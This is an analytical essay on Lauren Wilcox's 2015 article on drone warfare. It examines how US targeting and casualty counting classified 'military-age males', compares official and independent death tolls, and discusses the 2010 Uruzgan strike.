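# Lauren Wilcox's "Drone warfare and the making of bodies out of place"

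## How United States drone strikes classified the people they killed

"Drone warfare and the making of bodies out of place" is a short article by the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, published in 2015 in the journal *Critical Studies on Security*. It examines the United States' campaign of killing suspected terrorists and insurgents with drones, which are remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles. Wilcox argues that the campaign not only found enemies but also sorted people in a way that made some bodies appear out of place and so open to attack. For most of the years from 2002 to 2015, the government would not discuss how it sorted people, so the public record consists largely of leaks and of counts that outsiders kept.

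Wilcox directs the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies and received a doctorate in political science from the University of Minnesota in 2011, according to E-IR's *Author profile*. Her first book, *Bodies of Violence* (2015), covers torture, force-feeding at Guantánamo Bay, suicide bombing, airport screening and drones. In it she argues that nobody can account for political violence while treating bodies as "inert, apolitical objects". The article, part of the same line of work, is a short theoretical piece, and evidence about the strikes themselves has to come from other sources.

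### From named men to suspicious behaviour

On 3 November 2002 the CIA fired a missile from a Predator drone at a car in the Marib region of Yemen to kill Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner whose voice an analyst had just recognised on a satellite phone. The missile also killed four Yemenis whose names the CIA did not know and an American citizen, Ahmed Hijazi, whom it had not noticed. The presence of these five men did not prevent the strike, but the presence of women would have, according to an unnamed official quoted in Micah Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* (2012). The women of the party had left in a second vehicle, and the official said, "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired."

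A personality strike targets a person the attacker believes it has identified, while a signature strike targets unidentified people whose behaviour matches a profile of militants. Zenko, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the Marib attack a signature strike. This stretches the term, since the CIA fired because of al-Harithi's voice, not because of anything his companions did. Still, the problem of how to classify an unnamed man beside the target dates back to that first killing away from a battlefield.

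The CIA extended the programme to Pakistan in June 2004. Suchman et al. describe how targeting moved over the following years from named individuals to "signatures" or "patterns of life". In pattern-of-life analysis, analysts watch people's movements and contacts for long periods to establish what is normal and what departs from it. This analysis went badly wrong in the 2010 attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. In early 2008 President George W. Bush relaxed the rules so that operators no longer had to confirm a suspected leader's identity. They could hit a convoy that looked like that of a Taliban or al-Qaeda leader on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians low. One official told reporters that by that summer the test in Pakistan had become a "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

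Barack Obama inherited the practice. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, whose account Zenko retells, Obama did not at first realise that he had approved it. The CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see "a lot of military-age males down there", men associated with terrorist activity, without necessarily knowing who they were. "That's not good enough for me," Obama answered. But he let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he authorised them in Yemen. Shoker (2018), in *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, gives 57 strikes in total under Bush and 563 under Obama, the latter figure from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom that tallied the strikes.

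### Military-age males, combatants and civilians

The deputy director was using a phrase that Colin Powell remembered from Vietnam as "MAM", for military-age male. There, a helicopter pilot who spotted a suspicious-looking peasant would fire in front of him and treat any movement as evidence of hostile intent. A military-age male is a man or older boy whom an observer judges, by appearance, to be old enough to fight. Zenko found no definition in military doctrine, so the age limits vary. Shoker sets the minimum age at sixteen. American and Afghan forces could require biometric scans of "fighting-age" males from fifteen to seventy. The political scientist Nicholas Grossman, quoted in Gigafact's *Under an Obama-era policy, were some male bystanders killed in drone strikes* (2020), refers to anyone who appears to be between fourteen and sixty.

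The label has no legal standing. The law of war divides people into combatants and civilians, and an attacker may target civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about what counts as a direct part and when a member of an armed group stops being a civilian. Under Article 50 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. *Sex and Drone Strikes*, a policy paper on gender in targeting and casualty analysis, argues that being male cannot be enough to overturn this presumption, even in a district where most men are fighters.

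### The report of May 2012 and the official replies

On 29 May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times that Obama had embraced a method of counting casualties that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants", unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* reproduces the passage. Becker and Shane attributed this to "several administration officials", whom they did not name. Robinson (2012), in *White House Responds to Report on Obama's Role in Targeted Killings*, noted that the article as a whole drew on interviews with dozens of current and former officials and advisers. The officials reasoned that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, "are probably up to no good". The Times also reported that some officials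 had complained to the White House about "false accounting". The Bureau's account of the article, archived by Airwars, traces the formula to the Bush years.

An official who spoke to ProPublica anonymously accepted a much narrower presumption than one covering a whole "strike zone". If fighting-age males are in a house where the United States knows that people are making explosives or plotting an attack, the official said, "it's assumed that all of them are in on that effort". Another aide called the Times account a "wild oversimplification", although *Sex and Drone Strikes* records that officials did not deny presuming that unknown men killed in a strike were militants. There is good evidence that some such presumption existed, but not for how broadly it applied.

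A rule that readily counted the dead as fighters would help explain some strange official numbers. In June 2011 the counterterrorism adviser John Brennan claimed that for almost a year there had not been "a single collateral death". In *How Many Civilians Are Killed by U.S. Drones?*, Zenko compared anonymous officials' estimates of the dead in Pakistan. They gave just over 20 civilians and more than 400 fighters by April 2009, under 30 and more than 500 by May 2010, and about 50 and roughly 2,000 by August 2011. By these estimates, strikes killed up to ten civilians along with about 100 fighters between the first two dates, then only about twenty civilians along with about 1,500 fighters by the third. Zenko found this implausible. Better aim could also produce this pattern, but it would have had to improve remarkably in fifteen months.

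The administration replied in a footnote to *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force in Counterterrorism*, which the White House issued as a fact sheet in May 2013. It wrote that "males of military age may be non-combatants" and denied that it deemed all of them near a target to be combatants. This denial is consistent with the presumption Becker and Shane had described, which made an exception for men whom intelligence later cleared and so did not count *all* such men as combatants. It is also consistent with the bomb-workshop version.

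The same footnote also defines non-combatants, and this definition matters more than the denial. It excludes members of a belligerent party and people taking a direct part in hostilities, as the law does, but it also excludes anyone "targetable in the exercise of national self-defense". The White House published no test for deciding who belongs to this last group.

Three years later the administration repeated the denial. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), the official range for non-combatant deaths also includes people whom analysts had no sufficient basis for calling combatants. Like Article 50, this approach resolves doubt in favor of civilian status. It is hard to reconcile with the 2012 reporting unless the practice had changed in between, and there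 is some sign that it had. The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) cites former military and intelligence officials who had told the Los Angeles Times that week that the older practice existed until recently. The intelligence office wrote that new information might lead it to reassess a strike, but it did not say whether analysts had reviewed and reclassified the people killed from 2009 to 2012.

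### One strike under four counting rules

Suppose a missile kills ten people. Two are men whom intelligence had identified as militants, one is a woman, one is a small child, and six are men nobody can identify, one of whom was carrying a rifle. According to Shoker, the Bureau treated unarmed people as civilians. Suppose also that analysts applying the 2016 rule do not regard a rifle alone as proof of anything.

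| Counting rule | Combatants | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified men are combatants unless cleared after death (the 2012 report) | 8 | 2 |
| The same rule, after intelligence clears one of the six | 7 | 3 |
| Unarmed people are civilians (the Bureau, as Shoker describes it) | 3 | 7 |
| Doubtful cases are civilians (the 2016 official statement) | 2 | 8 |

Depending on how the dead are classified, civilians make up between 20 and 80 per cent of the same ten deaths. Under the bomb-workshop version, the count would include two civilians if the men died in a house where the United States knew of a plot. Otherwise, it would depend on what analysts could conclude about each man. To move even one name from the first row to the second, someone must have evidence about a dead stranger in a place that American investigators seldom reached.

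### The official figures and the independent counts

The intelligence office reported that 473 strikes between 20 January 2009 and 31 December 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By these figures, non-combatants were 2.4 to 4.7 per cent of the dead. One unidentified man per strike would add up to 473 people, about four times the upper official figure for civilians, so the default classification of unidentified men could easily determine the reported share of civilians.

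The release excludes Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria but does not name the countries it covers. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) took them to be Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya, and noted that the totals cover manned aircraft and ground raids as well as drones. The intelligence office reported that non-governmental estimates of civilian deaths for the same period ranged from 200 to slightly more than 900. In Shoker's comparison, the Bureau's range is 380 to 801 civilian deaths, about six times the official range. The minimum totals for all deaths are much closer, at 2,436 from the government and 2,753 from the Bureau.

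Shoker concludes that a small difference in definition, over whether boys and men count as civilians, explains most of the gap between the government's figures and the Bureau's. The figures give that conclusion only limited support. Subtracting the Bureau's minimum for civilians from its minimum total leaves 2,373 people, one more than the official minimum for combatants. On these low estimates, the two sides almost agree about combatants, and the Bureau counts some 316 more dead. If the government had only relabelled civilians as combatants, the totals would match and its combatant figure would be higher than the Bureau's. Subtracting the Bureau's maximum of 801 civilians from the same total leaves 1,952, about 420 below the official minimum for combatants, which is what relabelling would produce. Subtracting minimums and maximums that come from different versions of events is unreliable,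 though, and without a list of strikes nobody outside the government can say how much of the gap comes from relabelling and how much from deaths the government never accepted.

Two incidents suggest that both happened. An analysis carried by Common Dreams (2016) found no sign that the official estimate included either a 2011 CIA strike on a tribal meeting in Pakistan, which killed at least 35 civilians, or a 2009 cruise missile attack in Yemen, which killed 41, including 22 children. These deaths total 76, which is above the official minimum for all seven years but not above the maximum. A presumption that grown men were combatants might explain why many of the dead at the tribal meeting were not counted as civilians, but it could not explain the omission of the 22 children, unless some were older boys.

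The intelligence office explained the gap by saying that it had secret intelligence on who belonged to armed groups, and that militants planted false reports in the local press, which outside counts partly relied on. Both explanations are plausible, but the office released no cases that would let anyone check them. The Trump administration revoked the requirement for regular casualty disclosures in March 2019.

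### Counting the dead and choosing whom to attack

Becker and Shane's 2012 Times report described a counting rule, which analysts use to classify people after a strike has killed them. Critics of the report often confused this with a targeting rule, which determines whom a crew and its commanders may attack. Gabor Rona of Human Rights First, a former legal adviser to the Red Cross, told ProPublica that he had never heard of anything like the idea that a man's age and whereabouts "can make you targetable". Zenko presented the Times passage as the administration's method for signature strikes.

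*Sex and Drone Strikes* distinguishes, more clearly than most of the literature, three points at which officials might treat maleness as a sign of militancy: in the "signature" that prompts an attack, in the estimate beforehand of how many bystanders will die, and in the count afterwards. It calls the use in the count "reported" and the other two "possible". These labels fit the evidence, which documents a counting rule, though its scope is disputed, but not a rule that allowed a crew to attack a man merely for being of fighting age.

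There are hints that sex played a part in targeting. The CIA's deputy director described men on the ground to Obama first as military-age males and then as associates of terrorists, and the official in the Marib case said that the presence of women would have stopped the strike. In both cases the attackers also had other information, either a voice on a telephone or an association with terrorist activity. Sex may have been part of a signature without being sufficient, and the 2013 footnote does not rule this out. The casualty data cannot settle the question. Of 701 people killed in Pakistan whom the Bureau had identified by August 2014, 579 were male, but armed groups there consist mainly of men, so accurate strikes on them would also kill mostly men.

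The written rules did not require names either. Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013) noted that the fact sheet did not require identifying people before a strike. Northern Public Radio (2016) reported that the fuller guidance, which the administration declassified in 2016 after a lawsuit, required near certainty that an identified high-value terrorist "or other lawful terrorist target" was present. After the exemption became public, Zenko wrote that the CIA was exempt from the 2013 standards in Pakistan, where most of the strikes took place, and could keep targeting unknown individuals there.

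The way officials habitually counted people could affect the decision to fire when they estimated how many bystanders were present. The 2013 standards required near certainty that a strike would injure or kill no non-combatants. If the six unidentified men in the example were standing around the two known militants, with no woman or child in sight, an official who presumed that unknown men were civilians could not approve the attack, while one who presumed they were militants could, and might even count them as a reason for it. No public document shows which presumption officials used at that stage.

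## Wilcox's argument that targeting makes bodies out of place

Suppose a drone crew is watching a man walk along a rural road at two in the morning with a rifle on his shoulder. An analyst first logs him as a farmer, assuming that it is his turn at the irrigation channel and that men in this district carry guns. Then a colleague mentions that militants used the same road last week, and the analyst changes the entry to "fighter", though the man has done nothing new.

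Most people would describe the analyst as trying to find out what the man is, and perhaps getting it wrong. Wilcox's thesis is that the sorting also does something to him. It puts him out of place on a road where he was at home, and so opens him to attack. As an argument, the thesis needs three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who choose targets sort bodies by signs that they can see or have on record.
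2. They read those signs through assumptions about gender, race and place.
3. The sorting helps to make a person a target and does not merely detect one.
4. So some people become open to attack by being where they are.

### Where the phrase "out of place" comes from

In *Purity and Danger* (1966), the anthropologist Mary Douglas treated dirt as "matter out of place". Soil in a flower bed, for example, becomes dirt when it is on a kitchen table. On this view, nothing is dirty in itself. People see something as dirt only when it violates their system of classification, and they feel entitled to remove it.

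The sociologist Nirmal Puwar applied the idea to people in *Space Invaders* (2004), a study of women and ethnic minorities who had reached Parliament and the senior civil service in Britain. They had every formal right to be there, but the people around them still saw white men as the natural holders of those posts. Wilcox's title ends with the last four words of Puwar's subtitle, "Race, Gender and Bodies Out of Place". Sara Ahmed, a feminist theorist, argued in *Strange Encounters* (2000) that a stranger is someone we have already recognised as not belonging, rather than someone we fail to recognise. Her post "Wiggle Room", on the blog feministkilljoys, describes how non-white people feel cramped and nervous in spaces that "have become white", with no room to move.

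Wilcox also draws on Douglas's idea indirectly, through the psychoanalytic theorist Julia Kristeva, whose work she uses in *Bodies of Violence*. Kristeva used Douglas to develop the concept of abjection, the revulsion with which people expel whatever threatens the boundary between themselves and others. Wilcox's chapter on suicide bombing has "abjection" in its title.

Puwar's account fits the drone case awkwardly because her subjects entered buildings that other people had long occupied, whereas the man with the rifle is on his own road and the watchers are the newcomers. Douglas's version fits him better, since it does not require him to have come from somewhere else. He violates an order that exists on the analyst's map, where the road is a militant route, and an outsider with a missile can enforce that order on people who have never heard of it.

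### Embodiment in *Bodies of Violence*

*Bodies of Violence* opens with a NATO airstrike in northern Afghanistan in September 2009. The Taliban had hijacked two fuel tankers, got them stuck in a riverbed and decided to give the fuel to poor villagers who needed it for the winter. The strike killed between 70 and 100 people and burned them beyond recognition. Relatives could not identify their dead, so village elders decided whose body was whose by asking the grieving families how many members they had lost and giving out one body for each.

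This is an extreme case of embodiment, the idea that practices, rather than nature alone, produce a body's social meaning and its vulnerability. Wilcox argues that most international relations theory treats the body as a natural object that exists before politics and houses a self that makes decisions. In the book's first chapter, *Bodies, Subjects, and Violence in International Relations*, she instead treats bodies as "produced by, and productive of, social and political relations". In her summary of the book, reprinted in the post *Bodies of violence* on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog, Geographical Imaginations, she argues that nobody can understand violence without treating people as embodied. She also argues that politics forms the body, which is not naturally separate from other bodies, and that violence therefore remakes people and political communities as well as destroying them.

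The mechanism comes from the philosopher Judith Butler, who calls it performativity. Paul Kirby explains it in *Bodies, What Matter?*, part of a July 2015 symposium on the book at the international relations blog The Disorder of Things. A performative category appears to describe a fact but actually creates it. In one of Wilcox's examples, which Kirby cites, a person becomes a prisoner only when an institution imprisons them. Butler developed the idea to explain how repeated conduct makes sex and gender look natural. In another contribution to the symposium, *Violence, Norms and Embodiment*, the sociologist Kevin McSorley notes that Wilcox extends it to enmity and threat, arguing that security practices produce "risky/enemy/killable" bodies alongside safe ones.

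A reader who commented on Kirby's post objected to talk of producing bodies: "humans are mammals; they're born". Kirby replied that descriptions can change the people they describe, and that food, military training and medicine physically change bodies. He also admitted he had considerable doubts about the vocabulary. These doubts are reasonable, because "produce" can mean anything from relabelling a man to altering his body, and the plausibility of Wilcox's thesis depends on which meaning it requires.

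### Two other complaints about drones

Wilcox's objection would still apply if the crew identified the man correctly. Even if he is a fighter, the analyst changed the entry because of the road, and would have changed it for any farmer walking there that night. The most common objection to drones is different: they misidentify people, as when a crew takes a farmer for a fighter. Better cameras, longer watching or a local informant might fix that problem.

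Wilcox also doesn't think accurate casualty figures would be enough. In a passage Kirby quotes, she says that critics who answer military strategists by displaying the dead present the human being as "a body defined by its relationship to physiological harm or death", which she thinks reduces people to biology. This seems harsh on the organisations that keep independent counts. If a government records a dead farmer as a fighter, someone with a list of names has to contradict it, even if the list leaves out much else about the dead.

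In *Surveillance and violence from afar*, Wall and Monahan (2011) studied drones in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan and over borders and cities in the United States. They coined the term "drone stare" for surveillance that abstracts people from their context. From the air, the analyst sees a figure with a gun, but not the irrigation rota or the neighbours who could explain it. In their account the analyst lacks context, whereas in Wilcox's the analyst supplies it, by treating the road as a militants' road and the hour as one when honest men are asleep. Both can happen at once, and the lack of context makes it easier for the analyst to supply one. The two positions are close, since Wall and Monahan also write of a "dehumanizing translation of bodies into 'targets'". But restoring the missing context would fix the abstraction they describe without resolving Wilcox's objection if the analyst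 still read that context with the same suspicions.

### How assumptions turn a sign into evidence

Few would dispute that targeting relies on visible and recorded signs. Signature strikes do so by definition, and even in the 2002 personality strike in Marib, the CIA acted on a voice that an analyst recognised. But nearly all perception relies on such signs, so this premise does little to support Wilcox's argument without the assumptions through which observers read them.

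The obvious defence of those assumptions is that they are often accurate. If nearly all militants are men, then a person's sex is evidence, and an analyst who ignored it would lose information. An example with invented numbers helps to show how far this defence goes. Suppose the district has 10,000 adult men, 10,000 adult women and 500 militants, all of them men, and that on a given night half the militants are out on the roads with rifles. The chance that the man is a militant then depends heavily on how many men who aren't militants are also out on the roads with rifles.

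| What the analyst goes by | Chance that the person is a militant |
|---|---|
| An adult | 2.5% |
| A man | 5% |
| A man with a rifle on the road at night, if 5% of other men do this | 34% |
| A man with a rifle on the road at night, if 0.5% of other men do this | 84% |

Knowing that the person is a man doubles the probability that he is a militant, but only to 5 per cent. The rifle and the hour raise it much more. But the step from 34 to 84 per cent comes from a belief about how farmers in the district spend their nights, not from anything the camera recorded. An analyst who knows about the irrigation rota and one who does not can reason equally well from the same footage and reach opposite conclusions. This is the strongest support for Wilcox's second premise, and it does not require anyone to be careless or malicious.

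The presence of women would have stopped the Marib strike, which supports the premise as it applies to gender. The officials' reasoning in the 2012 report on counting supports it as it applies to place. According to Shoker, the term "military-age male" refers to the draft, yet people apply it to civilians who have no obligation to fight.

The claim about race is plausible but much less secure than the claim about gender, because there is less evidence for it. None of the rules and statements that the United States has published lists race as a criterion. Racialization, the process by which people are sorted into races and given traits such as dangerousness, could still operate through place, if analysts expect violence from the inhabitants of certain regions and call that expectation local knowledge. Comparing the man with an armed farmer in Montana proves little, because the United States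 is not fighting an armed group in Montana, so the difference in treatment has an explanation other than race. A fairer test, which the claim still needs, would compare how the same analysts interpret armed men of different apparent origins on the same road.

### Whether the sorting makes a target

A lawyer will correctly object that the man's legal status does not depend on the analyst's label. If he is a farmer on the way to his field, he remains a civilian even after the analyst calls him a fighter. Critics of drone strikes should welcome this objection, because if the label made him a combatant, they could no longer say that killing him was unlawful.

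The best reply on Wilcox's behalf is that "target" and "combatant" mean different things. A person becomes a target only when an attacker chooses to attack them, so the sorting can make the farmer a target while he remains a civilian. One could add that the legal classes have a political history. Helen Kinsella, in *The Image Before the Weapon* (2011), traced how ideas about sex, innocence and civilisation shaped the line between combatant and civilian. But an analyst must still apply the law as it stands. The reply does not depend on Wilcox's broader claim that politics forms the body.

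Read this way, the third premise is hard to dispute but close to a truism, since a police marksman who shoots a real hostage-taker has also "made" a target. Kirby makes a similar point about the book as a whole. He thinks that classifying prisoners at Guantánamo revalues their bodies more than it re-forms them, and that in Wilcox's cases politics mostly "intervenes on and shapes bodies" that already existed. Likewise, until the missile hits the man on the road, the new entry changes only what his body means to the people who can kill him. Wilcox could accept this and keep her conclusion, because that change of meaning is enough to expose him to attack.

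The premise could be true in a stronger sense through what the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping effects, which Kirby mentions in his answer to the sceptical reader. People learn how others classify them and adjust. Suppose people hear that men who walk that road at night with rifles die there, and nine in ten of the farmers who used to do it stay at home or leave the gun behind. The share of other men who fit the profile drops from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the analyst's belief about the road, false when the strikes began, is now accurate. For the farmer who still goes out because his crop needs water, the estimated chance that he is a militant has risen from 34 per cent to 84 per cent, though his habits have not changed. The classification has helped to create the fact it was meant to describe, which is performativity in Butler's sense. Militants would adapt too, perhaps faster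 than farmers, which would pull the figure back down, and theory cannot settle which effect is larger.

### Counting after death

The 2012 counting rule classifies people after they have been killed, so the classification cannot have caused their deaths. Critics who mistake it for a targeting rule often use it to support the claim that targets are made. *Military age males in US drone strikes*, from the charity Action on Armed Violence, calls the rule "the metric of deciding who is a legitimate target".

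The rule for counting the dead could affect later strikes, even though it doesn't select the men already killed. Suppose that over a year strikes kill ten armed men on the road, three of them militants whom analysts can name and seven of them farmers whom nobody can. If unknown men count as combatants, all ten are recorded as fighters, and a commander who reviews the targeting profile will see no reason to change it. If unknown men count as civilians, only three are recorded as fighters, and the commander ought to abandon the profile. This is the strongest answer available to Wilcox's defenders, but it depends on officials having used past counts to judge their profiles, and no public document shows that they did.

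McSorley brings in a related idea from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who argued in his work on ethnic killing that people sometimes attack because they are unsure who the enemy is, and that violence gives them a brutal kind of confirmation. McSorley did not apply this to casualty counts, but it describes the farmer's case fairly well. He was only a suspect while he was walking, but under a rule that presumes unknown men to be combatants, he is counted as a confirmed fighter once he is killed.

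### Whether the drone makes a difference

American soldiers sorted men by apparent age in Vietnam, long before they had armed drones. Shoker treats ground counterinsurgency and drone warfare together because the category "military-age male" singles out boys and men for different treatment in both. If a patrol would have stopped the man on the road for the same reasons, the drone did not make him a body out of place.

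Wilcox can largely accept this, because her own book applies the same theory to airport scanners, force-feeding and suicide bombing, so the theory cannot depend on anything peculiar to drones. In her opening post for the symposium, she does find drones distinctive because they let people watch and bomb others while the pilots sit thousands of miles away, "immune from bodily harm". Kirby describes the relation in Wilcox's account as a one-way intimacy that goes with one-way violence.

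At a checkpoint, the man with the rifle can put the gun down, show a card or name the owner of the field. He cannot respond to a drone crew in these ways, and may not know that anyone is assessing him. But the soldier at the checkpoint is frightened and has a few seconds, while the drone crew is safe and can watch for hours before deciding. Distance therefore removes one of the main causes of mistakes, along with the man's chance to correct them. Drones do extend the sorting to districts where the United States has no patrols or checkpoints. That claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that drone warfare creates the category of bodies out of place.

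The breadth that protects Wilcox's argument here also weakens it. McSorley observed that she finds the same underlying violence of norms in all five of the book's case studies, and he asked where her framework would begin to fail. A theory that fits every case cannot explain why one man is killed and another is left alone. The Marib strike suggests one limit, since al-Harithi's whereabouts explain little about why the CIA wanted to kill him. The thesis fits his companions much better, because they died for being in his car.

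### Howell's objection and Wilcox's rejoinder

The most searching criticism in the symposium came from Alison Howell, a political scientist at Rutgers University. Howell (2015), in *Bodies, and Violence*, asked whether feminist theory, and Butler in particular, was the best place to start. She also questioned whether a theory built on one idea of the body could account for the differences between people, though she conceded that Wilcox amply shows there is no single thing called the body. Her complaint concerned which scholars should explain this variety. Anti-racist, postcolonial and disability scholars have their own long traditions of thinking about bodies, and she did not want these treated as part of feminism. Wilcox had used early work by Margrit Shildrick and Jasbir Puar but not their more recent writing on disability and debility. Howell also doubted that Butler was much help in uncovering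 the racism in older feminist ideas about violence.

The objection has some force in the example of the man on the road. If he has a bad leg, his stick may look like a rifle from the air. If he is deaf, he will not react to a warning shot or the sound of an aircraft, and an analyst may read this as discipline. A profile of suspicious movement depends on an idea of how an ordinary body moves, which an analysis focused mainly on gender will miss. The concept of debility, the slow wearing down of a population's health, would also draw attention to people wounded by strikes, who are not included in a count of the dead.

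The international relations scholar Antoine Bousquet raised a related difficulty in *Secular Bodies of Pain and the Posthuman Martial Corps* (The Disorder of Things, 2015). He quoted the book's description of the body that societies treat as the norm: adult, young, healthy, male, cisgendered and not racially marked. He asked whether a military that cares only about efficiency would go on enforcing such a norm among its personnel. The description is even more puzzling when applied to people watched by drones. A man on the road may be adult, young, healthy and male, and there these traits make him suspect. Whether they protect or endanger him depends on where he is and who the watchers take him to be, so much of the explanation has to come from race and place.

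In *Theorizing Embodiment and Making Bodies ‘Matter’*, Wilcox replied that she had not set out to write a general theory of embodiment and was unsure that one was feasible or politically desirable. Her use of feminist theory was "not meant to be exclusive". She had started from a particular feminist problem, the exclusion of women from politics for supposedly having the wrong kind of body, and she agreed that anti-colonial, anti-racist and disability theorists had much to say. She wrote that some of their insights had been important to her analysis, though "not as fully fleshed out".

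This is a fair answer to the charge that she had claimed too much for one tradition, but she mostly concedes the point on race, where her case about drones most needs support. She returned to race two years later in *Embodying Algorithmic War* (Wilcox, 2017), which names it beside gender in the subtitle. There she argued that drone warfare is "both embodied and embodying", this time through a single well-documented attack, the killing of 23 people in Uruzgan in 2010.

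## Pattern-of-life analysis and the 2010 Uruzgan attack

On 21 February 2010, two American helicopters destroyed three vehicles full of civilians in southern Afghanistan, after a drone crew in Nevada had followed them for more than three hours and mistaken the passengers for Taliban fighters. Much of the critical writing on drones discusses this attack because so much of the record is public. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the crew's conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, and the military later released some 2,000 pages of its investigation. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) describes these files as the only public record of a military drone crew during a live operation.

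### How analysts decide what is normal

Analysts build a baseline of routine activity by watching a house, a road or a person for days or weeks and recording who comes and goes, at what hour and with whom. If two men from a household walk to the same field every morning, a strange car at midnight stands out. Somebody must then decide how unusual an event has to be to count as a departure from the baseline, and what the departure means. The car could have brought a bomb-maker or a midwife. If more observation doesn't settle which, the analyst falls back on beliefs about the people being watched.

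Whether the passengers' behaviour seems abnormal also depends on whom the analyst compares them with. Most of the passengers on 21 February were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had persecuted, from poor villages in Daikundi province. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, lists men hoping for work in Iran, students, shopkeepers going to buy stock and people with medical appointments. Three vehicles moving before dawn were abnormal compared with villagers asleep beside the road, but compared with other Hazaras crossing Taliban country, the passengers were taking a precaution by travelling together and in the dark.

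Nobody had watched these travellers before that night, so the Americans had no baseline for them and relied on local knowledge instead. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a later part of Gregory's essay, reports that Afghan troops on the operation said nobody drove down from there at night with lights on, and that they had seen fighters arrive as reinforcements this way. An American soldier told investigators that in so poor an area anyone with a vehicle was either Taliban or had Taliban support. Troops who expected an attack had good reason to listen to such knowledge, but it was about the Taliban's habits, and nobody in the crew transcript asks how other people got to Kandahar.

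When the passengers stopped at dawn to pray, a crew member concluded, "This is definitely it, this is their force." Taliban fighters pray at dawn, but so do other devout Muslims, so seeing a group pray barely helps to tell them apart. If an analyst puts the chance that a group is hostile at 30 per cent, and 95 per cent of Taliban groups and 90 per cent of other travellers would stop to pray, seeing the group pray should raise the estimate to 31 per cent. An analyst who wrongly believes that only 10 per cent of other travellers would stop will raise it to 80 per cent.

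The crew also reported "no females". This looked suspicious because families travel with women, so a large party of men looks more like a fighting unit. But there were women in the vehicles, and one survivor remembered that both men and women had got out at the prayer stop. The crew even remarked on people who seemed to be wearing jewellery "like a girl", but it had already decided that it was looking at fighters, so it took them for men.

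Holder and Gregory record a hostile interpretation for nearly everything the passengers did.

| What the watchers saw | How they read it | A civilian explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No visible weapons | Weapons hidden under clothing | The passengers had none |
| Three vehicles close together | A military convoy | Safety in numbers |
| A stop at dawn to pray | A Taliban habit | Ordinary religious practice |
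| A scuffle at the back of a truck | Possible human shields | People climbing back in |
| A turn away from the American troops | A move to attack from the side | The way to the highway |

The passengers' lack of visible weapons counted against them, although visible weapons would have too. The convoy's direction also counted against them, both when it drove towards the Americans and when it drove away. When investigators asked whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, the soldier directing the aircraft answered that it could have "travelled north".

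### From the first sighting to the strike

The operation began as a raid on Khod, a village in Uruzgan province where the Americans expected to find a Taliban bomb factory. Three Chinook helicopters took off with a Special Forces team at 02:45, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). The team found the village deserted and intercepted radio messages calling on fighters to gather for an attack. A few miles to the north, a gunship had detected vehicles heading south. Holder points out that only the vehicles' presence in the area connected them to the messages. Yet at 04:55 the team's air controller, the soldier who directs aircraft for troops on the ground, said that "those vehicles are bad" and that the team would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage".

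The gunship's crew could not make out weapons, so the controller brought in a Predator drone with a better camera. The drone's crew described the scene to him by radio. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the drone's crew typed messages, but they could not speak to the controller, so he learned what they had seen only if the crew told him.

At 05:36 the analysts reported at least one child beside a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The camera operator swore and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not a rifle, then told the controller about two "possible" children. When an intelligence specialist later read the analysts' messages to investigators, the word "possible" did not appear in them, although the specialist maintained that all such reports had been tentative.

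The question came up again at 07:38, when the pilot reported 21 military-age males and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about twelve, the pilot passed on "early teens", and the analysts agreed to "adolescents" and then cut the number to one. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder notes that nothing on the ground had changed during these two minutes. The controller later told investigators that a military-age male could be as young as thirteen, which is lower than any age limit outside writers give.

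By then the vehicles had turned west, away from Khod. The lead analyst, a civilian contractor according to the Los Angeles Times (2011), judged that they were leaving the area and wrote that they were too far away to be circling round to attack the Americans from the side. The crew did not pass this on.

At 08:46 two Kiowa helicopters attacked with missiles and rockets. The Predator did not fire. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the firing stopped when a helicopter crew saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present.

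Village elders identified 23 dead. The American investigators could confirm only 15 or 16, but the official announcement, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reported "up to 23" killed and 12 injured, and the army paid compensation for 23 deaths. Wilcox uses 23, which is the better figure given the payments. The dead included two children, according to Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011).

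### Wilcox and Allinson on the killing

Wilcox calls the attack a massacre. Her 2017 article draws on Donna Haraway and N. Katherine Hayles, feminist theorists of how humans and machines combine, to argue that data and cameras do not take the body out of war. She argues that drone warfare reproduces "gendered and racialized bodies" through three modes of embodiment: algorithmic, visual and affective (through feeling).

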